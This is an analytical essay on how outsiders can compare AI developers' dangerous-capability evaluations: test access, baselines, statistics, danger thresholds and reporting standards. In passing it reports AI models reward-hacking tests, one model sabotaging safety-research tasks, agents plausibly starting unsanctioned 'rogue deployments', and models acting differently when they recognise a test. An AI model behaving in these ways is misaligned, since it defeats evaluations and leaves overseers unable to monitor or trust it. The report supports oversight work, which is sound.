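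A developer can usually re-run its own models because it keeps their weights, and it can re-run a rival's model if the weights are public. Reflection AI ran 12 other companies' open models on the same 107 VCT questions as Beam, three times each, with the same limit on output. Beam tied for third place, and GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%. These scores are much better evidence of how the models compare than scores copied from 12 reports.

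Reflection AI also found a marking problem that it would have missed if it had only copied scores. The instructions used a dollar sign as a placeholder in the answer format, and some models included the sign in their answers, which made the marking software treat clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign from every model's answers before marking them. A company that had not noticed this might have reported a lower score for the same model on the same questions.

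Closed models are much harder to re-run. A competitor can use one only while its owner offers it, and OpenAI now labels o3 "no longer in production". The owner's safeguards can also stop the model from answering. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%, so a competitor would have few of its answers to score.

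The owner can remove this obstacle for a tester it trusts, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, but it has little reason to do the same for a competitor.

The competitor also needs access to the test. SecureBio shares the VCT with several developers, but Anthropic's set of 33 questions on bioweapons was private, so OpenAI could not have run o3 on it. If a company replaces a shared test with a private one, it can run all its own earlier models on the new test, but its rivals can't run any of theirs.

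## Whether baselines, scoring and danger thresholds can be matched

Readers need a model's score, a baseline, a clear scoring rule and a threshold to judge how dangerous the model is. Developers could match baselines and scoring rules with modest extra work. Thresholds are harder to match because developers have different attackers in mind and want different degrees of certainty before they say a model has crossed one.

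### Human and model baselines

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it knew as much as a specialist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added published scores from human experts to the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

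As the analysts pointed out, one of those comparisons favors Gemini. The experts took the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in a harder format than Gemini did, and would probably have scored higher on Gemini's version. The human scores also came from three separate publications, so no single group of experts took all six tests.

OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 both gave a human baseline for the VCT. Google gave labeled confidence intervals for its VCT results, but these two reports did not.

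A baseline can go out of date just as a test can. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic counts a VCT score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 45%, Opus 4.8 47%, Mythos 5 56% and Opus 5 59%. All four scored more than double that average, so the baseline no longer helps to judge which of them is more dangerous.

The same card uses several other kinds of baseline.

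| Test | Level Anthropic considers notable | Opus 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | A score above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| VCT | The experts' average, 0.221 | 0.59 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Success for all 10 pathogens with at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |
| RNA design and prediction | Better than three-quarters of 57 people; a second level is the best person's score | Passed the first level |
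| AAV capsid packaging prediction | Better, by reasoning alone, than an existing protein model | Passed |

Only the VCT and the RNA test compare the model with people. The 57 people who have taken the RNA test since 2018 were strong candidates from the US job market in machine learning and biology. Those who took it in 2018 had weaker software than those who took it recently, so the baseline combines results from different conditions.

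Opus 5 reached a notable level on four of the five rows, yet Anthropic concluded that it could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon. The two are consistent because Anthropic describes the RNA and AAV tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. But a reader who saw "notable" in one company's card and "below expert level" in another's could easily misjudge which model was more dangerous.

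Exercises with people can lack a baseline too. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five teams plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Every team had the model, so the exercise measured how much specialist knowledge still adds when people have the model. It couldn't measure how much the model adds, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

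Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 relies on a similar estimate. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both figures are graders' judgments. A control group would be better evidence but would occupy scarce experts for weeks.

### What counts as a success

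METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 rose from 6 hours to 13 when METR counted successes the model achieved by exploiting flaws in a test, known as reward hacking. If a rival model's estimate included such successes and GPT-5.4's did not, the rival could look about twice as capable even if the two models were equally capable.

Runs in which a model succeeds in an unintended way shouldn't always be excluded from its score. A model that tampers with the marking software hasn't shown that it can write a working program, but in a hacking test, finding an unexpected way in is part of the skill. If a developer published scores with and without these runs, readers could choose the one that suits their question.

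Scores also depend on whether a model gets credit for repeated attempts. Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind had first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

An overall score based on human ratings depends on how the developer combines them. Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help with weapons on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. If the first two gave it a 3, as the wording of the scale suggests, the median is 3 and the average is 2. With only three raters, replacing one could change the conclusion.

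### Chance differences in small tests

With only 33 questions, as in Anthropic's private bioweapons set for Claude Opus 4, luck has a large effect. If two models score near 50% and their results are independent, the difference needed to tell them apart at the 95% level is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 33) ≈ 0.24

That is 24 percentage points, or eight questions. On OpenAI's 108-question version of ProtocolQA the figure is about 13 points, and on the 322-question VCT it is about 8 points. A developer would need roughly 770 questions to detect a difference of 5 points.

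Comparing answers question by question can narrow this margin when both models take the same test. Suppose Model A gets 20 of 33 questions right and Model B gets 14, a gap of 18 percentage points. Two very different sets of answers could produce those totals.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 14 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| Second case | 8 | 12 | 6 | 7 |

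Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any such question, as in a coin toss. In the first case, A wins all six, and six tosses land the same way only about 3% of the time. In the second, A wins 12 of 18, and 18 tosses split at least that unevenly about 24% of the time. The same 18-point gap is therefore fairly good evidence that A is better in the first case and weak evidence in the second.

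Developers could make comparison possible by publishing which numbered questions each model got right, without revealing the questions, though a rival would still need access to the test. Readers would also want to know what the questions measure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that Anthropic's description leaves it unclear whether the 33 questions ask for simple facts or for planning, and that a single example would have helped.

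### How the danger thresholds differ

OpenAI's High level covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the company requires safeguards before it releases a model with these abilities. Its Critical level covers abilities that could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and requires safeguards even during development. Google's critical capability levels (CCLs) are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through the main routes Google foresees.

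METR quotes the companies' biological definitions as they stood in December 2025. The table adds Anthropic's two current levels, CB-1 and CB-2, from its September 2026 card. Google's and Microsoft's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Level | Who gets the help | Harm | Help from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Meaningful help in creating them, compared with the tools of 2021 |
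| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Significant help in making or obtaining them and using them |
| Google uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift compared with having no generative AI |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated one if the model works alone | Enables the expert, or does all the engineering or synthesis itself |
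| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | New weapons that could cause catastrophic harm | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Microsoft High | An expert, or someone with a science education | A new threat for the expert, a known one for the other | Meaningful uplift |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds concern help given to nearly the same kind of person, since OpenAI's "novice" has some technical training. But High requires only that a model could help create a weapon, while CB-1 requires that it could also help use one. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but not spread it could therefore reach High and stay below CB-1.

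Google's level describes the attacker's resources instead of training, and it depends on expected harm, meaning the likelihood of an attack multiplied by the damage. A model could therefore cross it by slightly improving the chances of many groups. OpenAI and Google also build a baseline into their thresholds. Both baselines exclude today's chatbots, so the thresholds don't rise as AI tools spread, as they would if a company compared its new model with the best one already on sale.

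The upper levels match less closely. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it ran a laboratory by itself and produced a known, regulated pathogen, but this wouldn't meet Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons. Microsoft's High level combines cases that OpenAI and Anthropic put on separate levels, so a High rating from Microsoft could be roughly equivalent to OpenAI's High or close to its Critical.

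xAI's framework divides risks into malicious use and loss of control, and relies more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most companies' policies do. A numerical limit is easier to check than a phrase such as "meaningful help". But its meaning depends on the test, so a change in the questions or the scoring can move the threshold without anyone rewriting the policy.

Companies also rewrite their policies. Anthropic's upper level for weapons once concerned help to moderately resourced state programs. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as well. Each verdict therefore needs to be listed with the date or version of the policy behind it, even in a comparison of one company's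 models.

For cyberattacks, developers may not publish verdicts that readers can compare. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for models that can carry out an attack without a person guiding each step, while Anthropic's summaries for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 include no equivalent level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* does assess the model against a cyber CCL. For weapons and loss of control, the report also uses a second set of levels, called TCLs, so "below the threshold" could refer to either set.

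### "Cannot rule out" and "treated as having"

The wording of a verdict can hide how sure a company is. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 offered the help with weapons described in its policy, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards. In 2026 it used wording that sounds stronger, saying it had "conservatively treated" several models as having CB-1 capabilities. But the September card for Mythos 5.1 says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model passes this threshold. Both phrases mean roughly that Anthropic is unsure whether the model has the ability and acts as though it does.

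OpenAI reached a stronger conclusion about Astra's hacking skills. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed the model did. The August statement resembles "cannot rule out", but the September one is a positive finding. A table that listed both Opus 4 and Astra as "threshold reached" would not show that the finding for Astra was stronger.

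Two companies could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adds safeguards unless it is 90% sure the model is below the threshold would treat the model as having crossed it. A company that adds safeguards only when the model has more likely than not crossed the threshold would report that the model is below it. Both companies would be reporting honestly, but readers would probably conclude that the first company's model was more dangerous.

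A company can also fail to rule out an ability because its tests are weak. A company with good uplift studies may be able to show that a model gives novices little help, while one with only a few multiple-choice tests may have to assume that an equally capable model gives them substantial help.

Anthropic gave some of its models the CB-1 label by comparing them with earlier ones. It applied the label to Opus 5 because it was broadly more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already had the label. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 5.5 while "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". The label now covers models that differ widely in ability, so it is little use for ranking them against each other or against a rival's models.

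### One threshold with two verdicts

Anthropic gave two different verdicts on its AI research threshold within two days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, with a stock-market filing from 10 November. In the card, Anthropic didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the filing, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed in current models.

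Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a reader who compared OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's could get either answer, depending on which document they read.

The quantity that the threshold refers to has been hard to define. Anthropic's policy had referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. In November, Mowshowitz cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. An estimate so uncertain and so close to 2 can't establish whether the model reached the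 threshold, especially if the estimate measures research activity and the threshold measures the resulting progress.

### Why strong results were supposed to mean safety

Thresholds are most useful when a company explains which results would cross them. Stein-Perlman's 2025 review of reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic found that the companies rarely did this. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests of o3, of which one was nearly saturated. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat the experts it was compared with. OpenAI didn't explain why these results left o3 below its High threshold.

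Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published scores from six multiple-choice tests without the expert baselines that would have made them look more worrying. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold. It gave levels of concern for many tests, but mostly didn't say what those levels meant or which tests had determined its judgment.

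Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the cyber results. OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never said what score would be sufficient. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that Google's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion believable, but Google gave no threshold either.

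*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* supports the criticism. It checked reports from the same three companies against the STREAM standard and found that none of the companies had concretely specified what results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

A company could reasonably object to publishing a cutoff score, because no single score settles whether someone can build a weapon and a cutoff would give its staff a target to stay below. It could still name the weaknesses that led it to place a model below a threshold, as Anthropic did in 2026. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because of its weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only experts would catch. Outsiders can look for the same weaknesses in the next model, but they still don't know how much improvement would put it above the threshold. Mowshowitz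 agreed that Mythos 5.2 belonged below CB-2, but asked what kind of higher number would have put it above.

### After developers began to rely on safeguards

Once the main developers conceded that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, they relied on safeguards to argue that the models were safe. Stein-Perlman found the evidence for these safeguards uneven too. Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans for filtering dangerous answers and decent evidence that the filters worked. Google had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI reported that even without filters its models answered 0% of harmful requests, or 1% when users tried to trick them.

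The companies also differed in which attackers they named when describing their protection against model theft. Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organized criminals and corporate spies, and xAI against a "motivated non-state actor". OpenAI didn't specify an attacker.

A company can change its safeguard standard as well as its danger threshold. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Stein-Perlman considered the change dubious because many employees could count as sophisticated insiders, and an outside attacker might break in through any of them.

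By 2026, readers could no longer infer a model's safeguards from its capability verdict, even when comparing models from one company. Anthropic judged that Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as the older Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5.1, it added limits on access to biology research that could also help weapons makers. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

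## What outside analysts have learned by comparing the documents

Several groups have tried to compare developers' results by studying what the companies published, without running the models. Some grade each report against a checklist or tabulate the tests it contains. Others convert scores into a common format so that software can flag mismatches. This work is inexpensive and needs no cooperation from the companies. Analysts have become good at spotting what a report leaves out, but have had much less success at working out the missing information.

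### A checklist for biology and chemistry tests

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed checklist. Version 1 applies only to question sets on chemical and biological risks, so graders can't use it to score red-teaming or human uplift studies. Developers can follow it using a three-page template and a model answer for each criterion.

| Category | Criteria | Most that can apply to one test | Example of what a report should state |
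|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | 3 | Which results would show that a model has or lacks the ability |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | 6 | How many questions the test has |
| Elicitation | 3 | 3 | Which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | 3 | How many times the testers ran the test |
| Baseline | 5 | 3 | How the testers recruited the human participants |
| Interpretation | 5 | 5 | How long staff had to study the results before release |

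At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to a single test because some are alternatives. For example, three apply if people grade the answers, and another three apply if a model does.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts separately scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons, but Google's report had only one initial scorer for lack of time. All three analysts then discussed the scores for each report and settled disagreements, voting in a few cases. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.

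The analysts first looked for the best example of each criterion anywhere in the three reports. They found examples that at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them in full, and none that met the other seven. No individual test met nearly that many. OpenAI's best-documented test, its rewritten ProtocolQA, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while its long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented test, its selection from LAB-Bench, met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

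The companies could improve their system cards a good deal by copying one another. Some fixes are very easy, such as stating the number of questions in a test, which they can find in the paper that introduced it.

The seven criteria that nobody met are harder to meet. They include a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The analysts suspect that companies withhold sample questions because they fear helping attackers or leaking the test into training data. They suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. Elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable, but companies could rely on independent attestation for those. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, which it could publish.

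A total out of 23 is a poor measure of whether readers can compare a score with a rival's, because every criterion counts equally. A developer loses as much for omitting a forecast of its next model's performance, which doesn't affect comparisons, as for omitting its elicitation methods, which can make comparison impossible. A report that met fewer criteria than another could therefore be more useful if it gave the elicitation settings. The detailed scores are more informative than the totals, and the analysts noticed OpenAI's use of an easier version of the VCT when they checked individual criteria.

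The results also cover only three reports, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The analysts chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available. All three analysts had helped write the standard, and they accept that other reasonable graders might disagree with some of their scores. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. Anthropic's 2026 cards support this, since they give token budgets and time limits for some tests, but measuring the change would require scoring those cards too.

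McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending STREAM to cyber and AI self-improvement would be fairly simple. Most of the criteria would carry over, but elicitation would need more attention. A single criterion now covers all elicitation techniques, and hacking tests would probably need separate criteria for the harness, token budget, time limit and number of attempts.

### Tables of who tested what

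The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers more companies in less depth. Its staff compile tables of each developer's tests for a panel of experts, who grade the companies. The institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covered seven companies in July 2025. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no dangerous-capability tests for the models it considered. The table below shows the institute's findings for the other four alongside the STREAM scores.

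| Model | Length of document | Pages on severe risks | Detail on biology and chemistry, according to the institute | Best STREAM score for one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 122 pages | 36 | High | 11 of 23 |
| o3 | 31.5 pages | 16 | Moderate | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 pages | 8 | Moderate | 5 of 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 14.5 pages | 1 | Minimal | Not scored |

The two methods rank the companies differently. The institute rated Anthropic's report above OpenAI's and gave OpenAI and Google the same rating. In the STREAM analysis, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best-documented tests met the same number of criteria, and each met more than twice as many as Google's. The institute probably gave Anthropic credit for breadth, since Anthropic reported at least ten biology and chemistry tests. The Google comparison is also inexact because the institute read the card for a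 preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the STREAM analysts read a later report.

Analysts also disagree about where information has to appear. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not explain how the company tested for deceptive behavior, but a separate technical paper did, and the institute listed the paper's details. STREAM is stricter and requires the details to be in the card itself. That rule makes sense for readers who have only the card, but it can make a company look more secretive than it is.

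Later in 2025 the Future of Life Institute produced a new table covering eight companies. By then xAI had published test results for Grok 4. The table lists at least five tests or test collections that two or more of the leading developers used.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | Yes | Virology troubleshooting test from SecureBio | Single-answer version | Text-only version |
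| LAB-Bench (biology) | Selected parts | ProtocolQA, rewritten as open-ended questions | Three parts | – |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (weapons-related knowledge) | – | – | Biology and chemistry | Biology, chemistry and cyber |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | Hard tasks only | 477 tasks | – | – |

Three of the five rows show that companies used different questions or formats. The rows for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and Cybench show no such mismatch, so a reader looking for comparable scores could start there. However, the institute's notes on method for Cybench mention tools and software but no token budget or number of attempts.

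A table like this also shows gaps in coverage that a reader of one card could miss. Anthropic had not tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risk, while Google had covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. xAI had reported nothing on AI research. When the institute looked again in 2026, Anthropic's expert red team for Claude Opus 4.7 included two chemists and nine biologists, but xAI still reported no results on AI research.

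### Turning the tables into grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Six of its 37 indicators concern risk assessment. They cover whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly it discloses its elicitation, human uplift trials, outside review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

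Seven experts sat on the panel, though not all graded every subject. They gave each company an overall letter grade for risk assessment, weighing the six indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D–. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) failed.

These grades can separate companies that do serious testing from those that do little, but they don't show which of the top three disclosed its elicitation methods most fully, since a company could make up for poor disclosure with a good program of outside testing. The institute says OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outsiders, but the lead was too small to change the letter grade.

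The evidence sheets behind the grades are more useful for comparing models. For biology and chemistry, they record that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each released the version of their model that they had tested in the final round. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round, though it described the changes. Google was also the only one of the four to place its model below its own threshold for help with weapons. Readers therefore have good reason to ask whether the changes could have affected that result, though these two facts don't prove that Google was wrong.

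The sheets also record that Meta ran its most sensitive tests of Muse Spark on isolated computers without external tools, so it described the results as a lower bound. A reader who compared those scores with results from a model tested with tools would underestimate Muse Spark.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't check what companies tell the public and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that does poor work from one that does good work but says little about it. Both may get a low grade, even though the first is more dangerous. The institute's index goes out of date quickly. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.7 as its flagship with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

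### What close reading of the cards turned up

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from July 2026, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines that card in detail and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers asked whether an outsider could verify what the companies reported, and did not test the models.

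Analysts found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. Some depended on internal test software or private scoring methods, and others on very large amounts of computation or on settings that customers can't use. OpenAI's and Google's results had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, where a model has seen test material during training.

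Anthropic disclosed more in its June card than its rivals did in theirs, but it left out certain details about contaminated training data that it had disclosed in earlier cards. A reader who saw only the June card would not know that Anthropic had stopped disclosing them.

Simula also pointed out a background safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly notifying users. This could mislead anyone checking Anthropic's scores. If Anthropic reported 80% on a difficult research test and an outsider using the public model got 65%, the outsider might blame the harness or suspect Anthropic of exaggerating, even if the safeguard caused the whole difference.

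The Simula researchers' strongest criticism was that Anthropic had quietly reported one result under a reassuring headline. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic included in the card, found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to study its behavior. Readers need the starting rate to judge how serious this increase is, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. The researchers also found comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

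Few people have time to read every model's system card. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take almost 32 hours. They cited the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's book-length reviews of individual releases as a sign of how hard the documents have become to follow.

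Analysts also found obstacles besides length. Some companies fill their cards with ordinary capability scores, while others give more space to safety tests or to the decision to release the model. The number of numerical results ranges from a handful to dozens. Many tests are close to saturation. Some of the most important properties, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, are hard to express as a score.

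Campsie and colleagues tried to solve the problem by summarizing each release on a card the size of a trading card. By the end of November 2026, their website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, had 28 cards covering releases from nine developers and a tool for comparing them. The card for GPT-6 Astra gives it a capability rating of 99 and shows its scores on interactive puzzles and advanced mathematics.

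The site's small cards make the main differences between models much easier to see, and the site also points out gaps in companies' reporting. But the cards have little room to describe the harness, the budget or the state of the safeguards. It is also difficult to keep the set up to date, and at the end of November it did not yet include Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2.

### Putting scores into one database

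In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) proposed a standard record for evaluation results and built a public database of them. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how they calculated the score. It can also include the model's answer to every question. By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, drawn from 31 formats.

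The project's software converts the logs of three widely used testing programs into its standard form, so contributors don't have to fill in the records by hand. One of these programs is Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute created and xAI used to test Grok 4. A developer that already uses Inspect could publish its settings in the standard form with little extra work, if it were willing to release the logs.

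If a setting is missing, the record leaves it blank instead of assuming a default, and if two sources disagree, the collection keeps both results. For example, testers using different harnesses got scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Someone who found only one of the scores would have no reason to doubt it.

Different programs can calculate the same measure differently. Batzner and colleagues calculated the perplexity of another Meta model, Llama-2-7B, as 5.47 with one program and 8.79 with another. The model performed equally well both times, but one program averaged its errors over tokens and the other over words, of which there are fewer. OpenAI's proposal to compare developers by perplexity would therefore have to specify the calculation as well as the text.

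Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built, uses these records to flag doubtful comparisons. It groups scores by benchmark, then by the part of the benchmark used and the scoring method. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the system, tells developers that the site flags two scores on the same benchmark if they differ in the part used, the scoring method or the units.

Evaluation Cards could also help readers compare system cards. A table organized by test name would put OpenAI's and Anthropic's ExploitBench scores side by side, but Evaluation Cards would list them under different scoring methods, so readers would see that the scores don't measure the same thing.

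The system also checks whether a record has the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For a simple test, this means the randomness setting and the limit on answer length. For an agent test, it also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. Reuel and colleagues found that every agent result in the collection lacked both the plan and the limits. They also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders had reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had reported none.

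Only one party reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That figure could mislead, because the proportion is only 7.2% among all pairs with more than one reporting party. The 51.9% figure is the better guide to whether two apparently matching scores will agree, since it covers only results that used the same metric, but it comes from a small and unusual part of the collection.

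The 5% threshold is also crude, because it is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. On a test with 40 tasks, two runs of the same model could easily differ by more than 5%. On a test with thousands of questions, even a 3% gap might reflect a real difference in setup.

All these figures describe AI benchmarks in general, such as tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, so they are not an error rate for dangerous-capability results. Reporting in system cards may be worse in that many of the tests are private and only the developer can report a score. But it may be better at documenting test settings, because companies such as Anthropic now describe some of them in the text of their cards, where automatic tools may miss them.

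### When the documents run out

Mismatches are easier to find than to explain. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with the official records from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. On one benchmark, the two sets of records had no questions in common, even though both testers had followed the same instructions. The researchers traced this to a change in row order in the software that prepared the data. On another benchmark, the model Pythia had scored zero in the official records because its answers were blank, but it gave real answers when the researchers ran it.

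They could find these causes because they had the individual answers and could run the models on their own computers. Outsiders usually can't do either with a dangerous-capability test, because the questions are often secret and the strongest models are closed. If a developer reports 17% on a hacking test without giving a token budget, an analyst can note the omission but can't learn from more system cards whether the developer stopped at 10 million tokens or 50 million.

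Analysts can also question companies directly, as the Future of Life Institute did when it sent a 35-question survey to all nine companies in its 2026 index. Some questions covered outside testers and their financial ties to the developer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, though it had answered for every earlier edition. Surveys work best with companies that are already fairly open, so they can widen the gap between what readers know about those companies and what they know about the rest.

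METR has obtained more information by working inside several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information such as how staff used them. METR examined the models' capabilities, their alignment and the companies' monitoring of them. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

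METR's exercise is the closest thing to a common set of questions put to several developers over the same period, and METR carried out a second one between August and October 2026. But the exercise addresses loss of control, so it does little to help readers compare results on biological weapons or hacking by outsiders. METR also stated its main conclusion for AI companies in general, so it doesn't show whose agents posed the greatest risk.

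METR's reviews of individual companies' risk assessments are more thorough. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had shared private material for the review, but METR still did not think the company's report adequately supported its conclusion, and criticized the report's analytical rigor, among other things. The conclusion itself may have been correct. Zach Stein-Perlman had made similar complaints in 2025 using only public documents. A company could answer such complaints by saying that the missing evidence was confidential, but that defense is weaker when the reviewer has seen some of it.

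Readers have to trust METR's account of material they can't see. METR says how much the companies removed, and in the pilot it reported that it had noted every redaction that hid information important to its conclusions. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. It lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. It carried out only three of those evaluations without the developer's involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

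## What happens when one outsider tests every model

An outsider who runs the same test on every model chooses the budget, harness and scoring, so doesn't have to work them out from system cards. The results are usually better evidence for ranking models than two companies' own scores, but each project covers only some models and some dangers. METR's main measure doesn't cover biology, AISI's newest test covers only one company's models, and Gray Swan mostly tests safeguards and conduct.

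### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

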